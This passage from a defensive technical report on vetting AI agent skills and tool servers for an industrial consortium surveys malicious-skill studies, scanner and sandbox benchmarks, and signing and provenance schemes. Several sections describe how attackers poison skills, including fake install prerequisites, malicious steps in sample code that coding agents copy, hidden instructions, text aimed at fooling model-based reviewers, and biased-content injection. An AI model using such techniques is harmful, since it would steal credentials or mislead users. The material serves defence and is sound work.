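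Liu and colleagues collected skills from two websites that index public code repositories. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake access keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers examined all 762 by hand and kept only those that showed intentional abuse.

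Most of the difference comes from one attacker. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues' sample also had a dominant attacker, who impersonated well-known brands and accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed cases. Without that attacker, the malicious share of their sample falls to about 0.07%. The choice of site may explain part of the remaining gap, which is roughly threefold. ClawHub was a new, fast-growing marketplace, which probably made it a more attractive target than an index of repositories.

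*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues ran only the 4.4% of skills that their pattern search had selected. They did not run the other 94,093, so their count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum.

The total also depends on whether researchers count identical copies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) documents 76 confirmed cases and counts each copy separately.

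Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend on what counts as malicious. Zhao and colleagues summarise a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk: 1,467 had at least one security issue, 534 had a critical issue, and 76 carried a confirmed malicious payload. A careless but honest developer can cause a security issue, but Wang and colleagues cite all 1,467 as malicious payloads, about 19 times the confirmed number.

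| Study | Where | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two indexes of repositories, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, without duplicates | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
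| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, later snapshot | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

The security company Bitdefender gives an even higher estimate. It found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The share on a single marketplace can evidently change more than tenfold within months, so the consortium should not base its procedure on any one of these numbers.

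### Malicious code in sample files

ClawHavoc depended on an open request to install something. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can succeed without such a request. A skill's documentation often includes sample code and configuration templates, which coding agents tend to copy into their own work and run. In experiments called PoisonedSkills, the researchers placed malicious steps inside these samples.

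One study used a language model to expand 81 attacks into 1,070 malicious skills, which cover 15 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It tested the skills in eight combinations of coding agent (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI) and model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The experiments began after the agent had loaded the skill, so they measure what happens once vetting has failed.

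Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination. When the researchers instead wrote the attack as an explicit instruction, it never succeeded against the best-defended combination. An agent that refuses an explicit instruction may therefore still copy the same action from an example.

Protection came partly from the model's training and partly from the restrictions in the agent software. When the researchers removed those restrictions, one model carried out 11.3 times as many attacks, while the number for another hardly changed. A pump maker therefore cannot assume that its agent is safe from a skill just because a partner's agent, running a different model, resisted it.

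Static analysis, which examines files without running them, detected 90.7% of the attacks, but 2.5% got past both the analysis and the model's own safeguards. After Qu and colleagues reported their findings, the developers confirmed four vulnerabilities and fixed two. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The consortium's reviewers should still examine sample code and templates as carefully as scripts, because an agent may run those too.

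### Pattern rules and model reviewers

A pattern scanner searches every file for a fixed list of warning signs, such as code that collects access keys or a command that downloads and runs a program. It is fast, gives the same answer each time and can identify the line that triggered the alert. However, it cannot determine the code's purpose, so it may also flag a legitimate price-comparison tool that needs an access key and contacts a server. Liu and colleagues' pattern search produced 4,287 candidates, 96% of which were not confirmed as malicious skills.

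A language model can compare what a component does with what it is supposed to do. The model reads the description, instructions and scripts together and applies criteria written in plain language, such as whether a tool requests data that its task does not require. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, works this way. However, a component's author may include text meant to influence the model, so the scanner's developers designed it to treat everything it examines as untrusted. The consortium should also give a reviewing model no credentials and no power to admit components.

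Guo and colleagues compared 12 set-ups of such scanners on MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they treat as harmless. The 703 real malicious skills in the set would have made a poor test alone, because two accounts had published 81% of them and most used the same fake-prerequisite trick. The researchers therefore added 3,214 generated skills, covering 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and hiding place. They included a generated skill only after running it with a real coding agent and finding evidence of the intended attack. The remaining 27 malicious skills came from the scanners' own test files.

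The table shows six of the 12 set-ups.

| Set-up | Method | Malicious skills detected | False alarms among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
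| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

The set-ups with a language model detected far more attacks but also flagged many popular, apparently harmless skills. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For example, Guo and colleagues also tried the prompt-injection detector Attention Tracker, which detected 100% of the malicious skills because it flagged every skill in the test.

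A scanner's detection rate also depends on the sample. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the real ones, because it detects the kind of malware that dominates the real sample. It detected only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials. If a vendor tests its scanner only on attacks collected from a marketplace, the result may mainly measure how well the scanner detects one campaign.

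Most scanners found it harder to detect attacks that exist only in the wording. AI-Infra-Guard detected more than 99% of the attacks that used code but 74.8% of those that used only instructions. It detected 35.8% of the skills that insert biased or false content into the agent's output, and Cisco's scanner with a model detected 32.1%. This matters a great deal to the consortium because a distributor that wanted more orders could use a skill that quietly favours the distributor's own seals, without any malware.

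Guo and colleagues' abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on instruction attacks, but their detailed results show that Sentry's scanner detected 97.6% of them. The benchmark may overstate how well model-based reviewers perform, because a language model decided whether most of the generated instruction attacks had worked. Attacks too subtle for a model to recognise were therefore less likely to be included.

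### Following data from file to file

A scanner that inspects files one at a time can miss an attack that no single file contains. Wang and colleagues give the example of a troubleshooting skill. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script sends the bundle to an outside server. Their system, MalSkills, looks for the connection in three steps:

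1. It extracts every sensitive operation from the text, configuration and code, such as reading a file or contacting a server. Fixed rules find the obvious cases, and a language model looks for others, including actions that appear only in prose.
2. It builds a graph that links each operation to the files, addresses and commands involved, and records where data may flow from one to another. In the example, a path connects the credentials to the outside server.
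3. It searches the graph for known attack patterns, and a language model then judges whether the connected operations make sense for the skill's stated task.

The researchers tested MalSkills on their benchmark MalSkillsBench (unrelated to MalSkillBench), which contains 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from ClawHub. MalSkills detected 92 of the malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, detected 93 but raised 22 false alarms.

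When the parts of MalSkills were removed one at a time, detection fell to 27% without the fixed rules in the first step, and false alarms rose from 5 to 49 without the language model's judgement in the last step. Removing the language model from the first step made almost no difference, perhaps because the test contained only already documented attacks. The choice of model mattered a good deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MalSkills detected 70% of attacks and raised 14 false alarms.

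Zhao and colleagues' scanner, SCS, takes a related approach. It translates a skill's instructions into simple program statements and joins them to the bundled code. Fixed rules then trace whether sensitive or untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. Because these rules make the final decision, the language model has less influence on the result. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS detected an average of 95.2% of the malicious skills across five models. Its alerts were correct 80.2% of the time, which implies that it flagged about 23% of the harmless skills. The test sets differ, so these results don't prove that MalSkills is more accurate.

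### Running the component in a sandbox

Reviewers can run a component in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it cannot reach anything valuable, and observe what it does instead of predicting its behaviour from its files. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, a sandbox that researchers in Hong Kong built for skills.

SkillDetonate starts an ordinary agent inside the sandbox and has it use the skill. Monitoring software records operating-system activity, because a program must read sensitive data and send it somewhere to steal it. If the skill writes new instructions while it runs, the sandbox makes the agent carry those out too. The system also labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and tracks the label through files, programs and the model's context. It raises an alert when, for example, labelled data leaves the machine.

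According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, SkillDetonate detected 87% of real malicious skills and 97% of attacks in an artificial test set, where its false-alarm rate was about 2%. The researchers also found that disguised malicious skills passed most of the scanners they tested.

The sandbox's main limitation is that it records only what the agent does during the test. If the agent doesn't follow a malicious instruction, the skill appears harmless, but a different agent, or the same one with another request, may later follow the instruction. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by running each candidate three to five times with varied inputs. A consortium has an advantage because its members know which requests their agents will receive and can use those in the test.

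Each test takes about two and a half minutes. Testing all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection would take 171 days on one machine, but testing the consortium's 40 components would take less than two hours.

### How many alerts are real

The value of an alert depends on how common malicious skills are. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is dp / [dp + f(1 − p)].

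Suppose the secretariat runs 10,000 skills through SkillDetonate, with a detection rate d of 87% and a false-positive rate f of 2%. At Liu and colleagues' prevalence of 0.16%, about 16 of the skills are malicious. The sandbox flags 14 of them, along with about 200 harmless skills, so 6.5% of the alerts are real. At the 11.9% that Koi found on ClawHub, about 1,194 skills are malicious. The sandbox flags 1,038 of them and 176 harmless ones, so about 85% of the alerts are real.

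A clean result is also less reliable at the higher prevalence, where about one in 57 of the skills that pass is malicious, compared with about one in 4,700 at the lower prevalence.

The 87% in the calculation comes from tests on real malicious skills, but the 2% false-alarm rate comes from the artificial test set, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary marketplace skills could be higher or lower.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much a false-alarm rate can differ between a test and a large scan. MalSkills raised false alarms on 5% of the harmless skills in its test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills they later scanned. It raised only 620 alerts, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. The other 220 amount to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.15%. The difference may arise because the harmless half of the test consisted of popular skills,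 which may do more things that resemble an attack than the average skill does. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the large scan missed.

The share of alerts that reviewers confirmed as real also varied by registry. It was 91% on ClawHub (230 of 252) and 26% on Skills Directory (25 of 97). The secretariat should therefore keep its own record of alerts and outcomes instead of relying on a vendor's accuracy figure.

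False alarms are a much smaller problem for the consortium than for a public marketplace. With 40 components and a 2% false-alarm rate, the secretariat would expect fewer than one false alarm, and a person can easily investigate every alert. Even at Sentry's rate of 23.4%, there would be about nine. The consortium can therefore use a sensitive scanner that a marketplace with a million listings could not use without a very large team of reviewers.

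### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 13% of malicious components, a second with the same error rate could reduce the misses to 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), but only if their errors are independent. If two members run the same scanner, they will together still miss close to 13%.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of the missed components, 6.5% of all malicious ones, would deceive any reviewer, and that reviewers' errors on the rest are independent. Two reviewers together would then miss about 7%. A third or fourth reviewer would hardly help, because nearly all the components still missed would be ones that deceive everyone.

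A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can stop a component, the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to about 4%. If the consortium rejects a component only when both object, the rate falls to 0.04%, but detection drops from 87% to 76%. Guo and colleagues saw this trade-off when they paired conventional code scanners with prompt-injection detectors. Several pairs detected every malicious skill but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

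A sandbox is best paired with a reviewer that relies on different evidence. A person or model that reads the files can notice an instruction that the test agent skipped, and the sandbox can reveal what a script does when its code is hard to follow. Guo and colleagues have released their benchmark, so before the consortium relies on this combination, the secretariat could test both methods on it and count the malicious skills that both miss.

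### An admission procedure for the consortium

The following procedure puts these checks in order and assigns each to someone.

1. **The sponsor applies.** The member that wants the component submits a complete copy. It states the task, the data the component needs and every outside address it contacts. Reviewers need this statement because the same action can be normal in one tool and theft in another.
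2. **The secretariat checks the package.** It confirms that nothing is missing and establishes who published it, which may include checking a signature.
3. **The secretariat reads the files.** A pattern scanner and a language model examine the descriptions, instructions, scripts, sample code and templates together.
4. **The secretariat runs the component in a sandbox.** It plants fake access tokens and fake prices, uses typical requests from the sponsor, repeats each one several times, and lists any instruction or script that never ran.
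5. **Another member reviews it independently.** This applies to any component that can spend money, or that handles access tokens or confidential prices. The second reviewer must not be the sponsor and must use a different scanner or a human reader.
6. **A named person at the secretariat decides.** Either reviewer can stop a component, but only this person can release it.

The secretariat should reject a component without further discussion in four cases:

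- It requires software that is not in the package.
- It sends planted tokens or prices to an address that the sponsor did not declare.
- It contains instructions hidden from human readers, or code that the reviewers cannot make readable.
- It tries to change the agent's standing instructions or settings, or the way the agent uses other tools.

Other findings need human judgement. A person should examine any alert that the component's task might explain, any disagreement between reviewers, and every part that did not run in the sandbox. Remote tool servers always need this examination because the software company keeps the code, and reviewers can check only the descriptions and the answers to test calls. The person should also ask someone who knows the parts trade to read any text that recommends a product or supplier. Two of the better scanners missed about two-thirds of the skills that inserted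 biased or false content, whereas a bearing specialist may well notice that a seal is the wrong replacement.

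## Verifying who made a component and how

The secretariat's review protects the pump maker only if the pump maker's agent later loads the same files the reviewers approved, and if the company named as the publisher really supplied them. The pump maker can check both using the component's provenance, which is the verifiable information about who made it, from what and by which process.

### Hashes and signatures

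A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the secretariat records the hash of the package it reviewed, the pump maker can check whether the package it received has the same hash.

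The comparison is worthless if an attacker can also replace the recorded hash, so publishers add a digital signature. A publisher creates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. The publisher uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

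The pump maker must still know whose public key it has, because an attacker can create a key pair and sign a malicious skill under a similar company name. Every check therefore starts from a member's root of trust, the set of keys or identities it has decided to accept.

### From source code to the pump maker's agent

Suppose a small software company wrote the seal-buying skill from the earlier example, including its script for translating part numbers, and keeps the source files in an online repository. A hosted build service packages the files with the libraries the script needs, the secretariat reviews the package, and the pump maker's agent software downloads it. Something can go wrong at each stage. The records in the table are attestations, which are signed statements about an item.

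| Stage | What an attacker might do | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Slip in a change that no colleague reviewed | in-toto statement about the review | The secretariat confirms that an authorised person reviewed this version |
| Build | Package different files | SLSA build provenance | The secretariat compares the source version and build service with the expected ones |
| Signing | Publish under the company's name | Sigstore certificate and log entry | The secretariat checks that the identity is the company's |
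| Contents | Exploit a flaw in a bundled library | Bill of materials | The secretariat looks up each library in a list of known flaws |
| Admission | Swap the package after the review | The secretariat's signed approval, with the package's hash | The pump maker's software verifies the approval |
| Loading | Alter the download | The same approval | The software hashes the download before the agent reads it |

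in-toto connects the stages. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe it as signed data about each step, with which a verifier can check that the expected steps produced the files a user receives. The verifier follows the hashes, because the output of one step should be the input of the next. If someone replaces a file between the review and the build, the hashes no longer match.

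SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the build step in more detail. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a SLSA provenance record identifies the finished file, the build service, the build instructions and parameters, and the dependencies. The build service should sign this record instead of the developer, because otherwise an intruder on the developer's laptop could forge a record of a build that never happened.

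Sigstore lets publishers sign packages without keeping a long-term private key. A developer or build service logs in with an existing identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new, short-lived key. The publisher signs the package and discards the key, and the signature is recorded in a public log called Rekor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites research reporting that this greatly reduces the work of managing keys. An old key is useless to a thief, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's login can request a certificate for a new one.

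A bill of materials lists what a package contains. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and Koch notes that both now cover AI models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. He also describes a tool that builds these lists from running AI systems and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The consortium should use the same labels. For example, the price-comparison company can declare which model its server uses, but nobody outside the company can observe it.

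None of these records identifies an AI agent that wrote the code. Kainan and Hershman, of the software-distribution company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each code change to the agent sessions behind it. The record would list the model, the agent software, the tools, an accountable owner and any human reviewer. They describe the design but do not report any use of it.

### An example record

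A simplified build record for the seal-buying skill, with invented values, might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "name": "seal-buying-skill-1.4.zip",
    "sha256": "9f2c...e81b"
  },
  "predicateType": "build-provenance",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "build-service.example",
    "source": "repository.example/seal-skill",
    "sourceVersion": "7b3d...40aa",
    "dependencies": ["part-number-table 2.1"]
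  }
}
```

The three parts follow in-toto's format. The subject is the file the record is about, the predicate type is the kind of claim, and the predicate is the claim itself. A signed envelope encloses all three. The pump maker can learn from the record which build service made this exact package and from which source, but not whether anyone reviewed the source.

A draft proposal for another package system, under discussion on GitHub, lists four checks for software that receives such a record. The software verifies the signature, the certificate behind it, and the proof that the public log contains the record, then checks that the record's subject matches the downloaded file. One commenter adds that the software should always compute the file's hash itself instead of relying on a hash from the repository's index. The consortium needs a fifth check, that the identity in the certificate is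 the one it expected, because anyone can obtain a valid signature under some identity.

The price-comparison tool has no package to hash, because it runs on the software company's own computers. Its publisher can still sign the tool's definition. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing*, a design from a small open-source project, attaches a signature, a certificate and a log entry to a tool's name, description and input format. A member could then detect an altered description. Sharif also covers signed tool definitions in an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not a standard. The signature does not cover the code on the server, which the company can change at any time.

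### Why the log needs a tree, and members need to compare roots

A company cannot tell from its own signatures whether someone else has been signing in its name. A transparency log lets the company check by making every signature public. The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection.

Most of this depends on a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root.

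Suppose a log has eight entries and the pump maker wants proof that its skill is the third. The operator sends an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The pump maker hashes its own entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should arrive at the root.

Three hashes are enough because each one doubles the number of entries the calculation covers, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A proof for a log with N entries needs about log2(N) hashes. For a million entries that is 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes per hash the proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one more hash.

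The operator can use a similar proof to show that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries. Neither proof detects an operator that keeps two logs. It could show the pump maker one log with a forged signature for a malicious skill, and show everyone else a clean log. Each log has its own root, so the proofs for both logs pass. The skill's real publisher would recognise the forgery but is shown only the clean log.

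Members can catch this by comparing roots. If two members hold roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the operator has kept two logs. If one member's log is longer, it can request proof that the longer log extends the shorter one. A pump maker that is the only victim will discover the fraud by comparing roots with any other member. If the operator has split the 25 members into groups of 12 and 13, one comparison between two random members reveals the fraud 52% of the time, so a few more comparisons are enough. Members should exchange roots over a channel that the operator does not control.

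### Attested Tool-Server Admission

When an agent connects to a remote tool server, encryption confirms that it has reached the right address, and the login confirms that the user may use the server. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that neither shows whether the user's organisation has approved the server as a source of tools, or what level of sensitive data it has approved the server for. Metere's company, Enclawed, had this problem when it wanted its own agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

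Under his proposal, each server publishes a small signed document at a fixed location on its website. The document lists the server's identity, publisher and version, the name of the signing key, and a clearance level on an ordered scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. Before the agent uses a tool, the host (the application that runs the agent) fetches the document and makes eight checks, refusing the server at the first failure.

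1. The document is readable and declares an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is in the host's root of trust.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The root of trust allows this key to vouch for the claimed clearance.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server is at one of them.

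The fifth check prevents a publisher from expanding its own authority. If the consortium authorises the price-comparison company's key only for claims about public data, a claim to handle confidential prices fails even if its signature is valid.

Passing all eight checks admits the server but does not approve its tools. A server can add tools later, and a typical host offers the model every tool the server lists. Metere's host therefore keeps a separate list of approved tools for each server. For example, Enclawed's agent may search mail and create drafts through Gmail, but if injected text tells it to delete everything, the host blocks the call before it reaches the network. The host also records each decision in a hash-chained log. In a permissive mode, it only warns when a server fails a check and leaves the decision to the host's operator.

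All 48 of Metere's tests passed, including 20 that simulated attacks. The host refused 31 disguised tool names, accepted two valid documents and rejected 12 invalid ones. The attack tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which had not checked the web address. Metere then used a language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks in bulk, and the host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. These results add little evidence, as Metere partly acknowledges, because the tool check accepts only exact matches and a model cannot forge a signature without the private key. In a live test with Gmail, the host let an approved tool through and blocked another.

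Metere tested his own company's product and did not measure delay. The live test also left out the central part of the proposal, which depends on a signed document that Google does not publish. Enclawed relied on its own signed record of the connection instead.

The design has two gaps that matter to the consortium. The list of web addresses is optional and the document is public, so an impostor could copy any document that lacks the list to its own server and pass verification. The consortium should make the list compulsory. The signed fields include a version number but no hash of the server's code or tool descriptions, so the price-comparison company could change both and keep the same valid document. Metere leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring. He also lists a way to revoke compromised keys as future work.

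### Signed requests with enforced logging

In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) instead sign each request that an agent makes to a tool. They call the record of one request a manifest and write it as M = (M_u, M_m, τ), where M_u is what the user can see, such as the task, M_m holds the execution details, including the tool, the permitted actions and the applicable policy, and τ is a timestamp.

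When the pump maker's agent tries to order 400 seals, the system would build a manifest and compare it with the firm's rules. If the tool, the permissions and the time are acceptable, a protected module signs the manifest's hash with a key the model can never access. Before hashing, the system puts the fields into a standard order and layout so that manifests with the same content have the same hash. Once the hash is signed, the system verifies the signature, adds the manifest to a transparency log and runs the tool. If any check fails, the process stops.

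The signature comes from the pump maker's side, so it shows that the firm's own system authorised the request. It does not show who made the tool, and the researchers exclude supply-chain compromise. The consortium could therefore use the method alongside build provenance, but not in place of it. The method would help most after an incident, when the pump maker needs to prove what its agent requested.

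The team generated up to 50,000 manifests with three language models and mixed in expired, altered and unauthorised ones. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid requests. Verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. Total overhead was less than 5%.

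The researchers also switched off one component at a time:

| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Replayed requests detected | Completeness of audit records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Without the time check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| Without the standard layout | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

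An acceptance rate of 0.8% means eight out of 1,000 invalid requests got through. Forged signatures cannot explain this, because a forgery has a negligible chance of succeeding by the paper's estimate. The errors more likely came from the rules or the software around the signatures.

Reliability looks like a bigger problem than delay. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at every scale, and Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the time key revocations took to spread. A system that blocks whatever it cannot verify would refuse orders because of such delays.

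All these figures warrant caution because the workloads were synthetic and the list of experimental settings still has unfilled placeholders for the hash function, the signature scheme and the number of repetitions. The paper's mathematics for the log is also inconsistent. It claims proofs of length log N, which a Merkle tree provides, but its formula for adding an entry hashes the previous root with the new entry. This produces a chain, in which the proof for an old entry needs a hash for every later one.

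### What MCP has adopted

The MCP specification has no comparable mechanism. The list of changes for the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes neither signed tools nor server attestation. Servers must now state their identity on request, but this does not verify it. The revision also removed the opening exchange between client and server, which Metere had proposed using as a second way to deliver his document. His main route, publishing the document on the server's website, still works.

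Adoption does not look imminent. The Model Context Protocol roadmap that followed has five priorities, and the most relevant one concerns the identity of agents that call servers, not of the servers themselves. Maintainers spend less time on proposals outside the five. However, the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group covers signed assertions, roots of trust and unsigned packages, although its job is to pass proposals on to other groups. Optional extensions can also move from experimental to official status through a formal process. Metere's paper cites a proposal number in its acknowledgements but elsewhere describes the proposal as not yet submitted.

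The official Model Context Protocol registry requires publishers to prove that they control their namespace, for instance through a GitHub account or a domain name. The protocol's documentation leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces. For one package format, publishers must supply a SHA-256 hash, but the registry does not validate it. An attacker who owns a misleading name can still pass the namespace check, and look-alike names remain a problem, according to Singh in *The State of MCP Registries*, published by the security vendor SafeDep.

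In November 2025, the registry's maintainers discussed recording where a server was published so that federated registries like the consortium's could filter by it. Ten months later, Ercan (2026), whose company sells such infrastructure, wrote that provenance that works across registries was still missing. He recommends packaging tool servers in the software container format, which already has signing and attestation tools. *From unknown to verified*, by the vendor Stacklok, describes a product that already checks Sigstore attestations for MCP servers. The consortium can therefore demand build provenance without waiting for MCP, but only from publishers that produce it.

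### Valid signatures on malicious software

The main objection is that a signature shows where a component came from and that nobody has altered it since, not that it is safe. Two well-known attacks illustrate this. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into a software company's updates, which about 18,000 organisations downloaded. Enyedi recounts that the updates carried trusted signatures. In the XZ Utils attack, someone spent a long time gaining the trust of a volunteer project, received permission to change its code, and hid a backdoor in test files and build scripts. Almost 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the project. Better signatures would only have confirmed, correctly, that the change came from an authorised contributor.

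Applied to the consortium's threat model, the objection holds for some attackers and not for others.

| Attacker | Result of the check | What the record still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor who uses a known company's name | Fails, if members check for the expected identity | Evidence of the attempt |
| Malicious publisher | Passes | A link to everything else the publisher signed |
| Intruder with a publisher's login | Passes | A log entry that the real publisher can notice |
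| Intruder in the build service | Passes | A list of packages built during the intrusion |
| Registry operator who swaps a package | Fails, unless the operator also has the signing keys | Proof that the package changed after approval |

Another risk is that people assume a signed claim is true. Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature does not show that the signer's claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. A company could sign a statement that its skill had passed a security review when nobody had reviewed it.

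To prevent this, Koch proposes that an organisation decide in advance which properties each source of evidence can establish, and reject evidence from that source for any other property. A build service can establish which files went into a package but not whether they are safe, and a bill of materials that lists a component's parts doesn't thereby establish that the component meets its requirements. In the consortium, only the secretariat and the second reviewer should be able to establish that a component passed review, whatever the publisher has signed.

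### Impersonation, blame and recall

In the largest study from the previous section, one impersonator of well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. Members who accepted those brands' skills only under the brands' verified identities would have rejected all of that impersonator's skills. This check does not help with an unknown publisher, because there is no genuine identity to compare against.

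Signatures also help investigators assign blame. If the seal-buying skill steals access tokens, its record shows whether the malicious code was already in the source, was added during the build, or was added after the secretariat approved the skill. Each possibility points to a different company. A signing identity may be only a free email account, so the consortium should require each publisher to link its identity to a legal entity by contract. Even then, investigators can use a signature only to decide whom to question first, because it cannot show whether the publisher was dishonest or hijacked.

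Recall may be the most practical benefit. If researchers find a backdoor in a library for reading spreadsheets, the secretariat can check the bill of materials for each of its 40 components and find, say, three affected packages. It then sends their hashes to the 25 members, and each firm can search its machines for exact matches. Without these records, every firm would have to open every package. The search misses remote servers whose operators supply no list or an incomplete one.

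These benefits depend on members refusing components whose records are missing. Kainan and Hershman point out that their signed envelope makes alteration detectable but does not prevent deletion. If the pump maker's software accepts a package when it can't find the record, an attacker can bypass the check just by removing the record.

### Who should hold the root of trust

Metere leaves this choice to whoever deploys his system. He assumes each host has one operator and a root of trust that nobody can change while the host is running. A federation has 25 operators, and they have three main options.

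The secretariat could hold a single signing key that every member accepts. This is cheap and easy to administer, but the consortium's threat model includes the secretariat as a possible attacker, and anyone who stole the key could approve malware for all 25 firms.

Each member could instead keep its own list of accepted publishers, so that no single theft would affect everyone. But if the tools come from 15 publishers, the members would have up to 375 relationships to maintain, compared with 40 when the secretariat acts between them and the publishers. Each member would also have to remove a hijacked publisher by itself.

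The members could also share control of approvals through a threshold scheme, in which several members each hold a key and an approval is valid only if enough of them sign. If each of five keys has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, a scheme that requires three signatures has about a 0.008% chance of being compromised, or roughly one in 13,000. This advantage over a single key shrinks considerably if all five members keep their keys in the same product, because one flaw could then expose every key. Approvals also stop when three of the five signers are unavailable.

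A mix of joint and central control seems best for the consortium. Five members would jointly hold the root key and use it rarely, mainly to authorise the secretariat's everyday key. Metere's fifth check can limit what that everyday key may approve. The secretariat alone could admit a unit converter that handles only public data, but a tool that spends money or sees confidential prices would need three members' signatures. Different operators should run the transparency log and the registry, so that the secretariat cannot both approve a malicious component and hide the approval.

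### What it costs small publishers

A large software company probably already has an automated build service and can add signing to it. A two-person company that sells one part-number skill may build its packages on a laptop. With Sigstore, it doesn't have to guard a long-lived key, but it still has to move its builds to a hosted service, produce a bill of materials and fix the process when a check fails. Enyedi cites research on Sigstore users that found adoption depends heavily on how well signing fits into developers' existing work.

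Attested Tool-Server Admission also points out that a signed document is useful only to hosts that accept the signing key, so a small company has to persuade each customer to trust it or find an organisation that will vouch for it. Better tools would not remove this burden. Metere argues that a common standard would at least let the company publish one document instead of a different one for each vendor's system.

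If the consortium rejects every component that lacks full provenance, it may lose useful tools and come to depend on a few large suppliers. The secretariat could instead take a small publisher's source files, build the package itself and sign the result. The record would show that the secretariat built the package and which files it used, but not who wrote them, so the reviewers would have to examine those files more closely. This is affordable for 40 components, and the secretariat could charge the member that sponsors the tool.

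## Keeping an approved component from changing

The seal-buying skill that the secretariat approves in March may have changed by the time the pump maker's agent uses it in June. Programmers call this weakness "time of check to time of use" because something can change after a system checks it and before the system relies on it. For an agent's components, that gap can last months. An attacker who can change a component during that time doesn't need to get anything malicious past the reviewers.

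### What can change after the review

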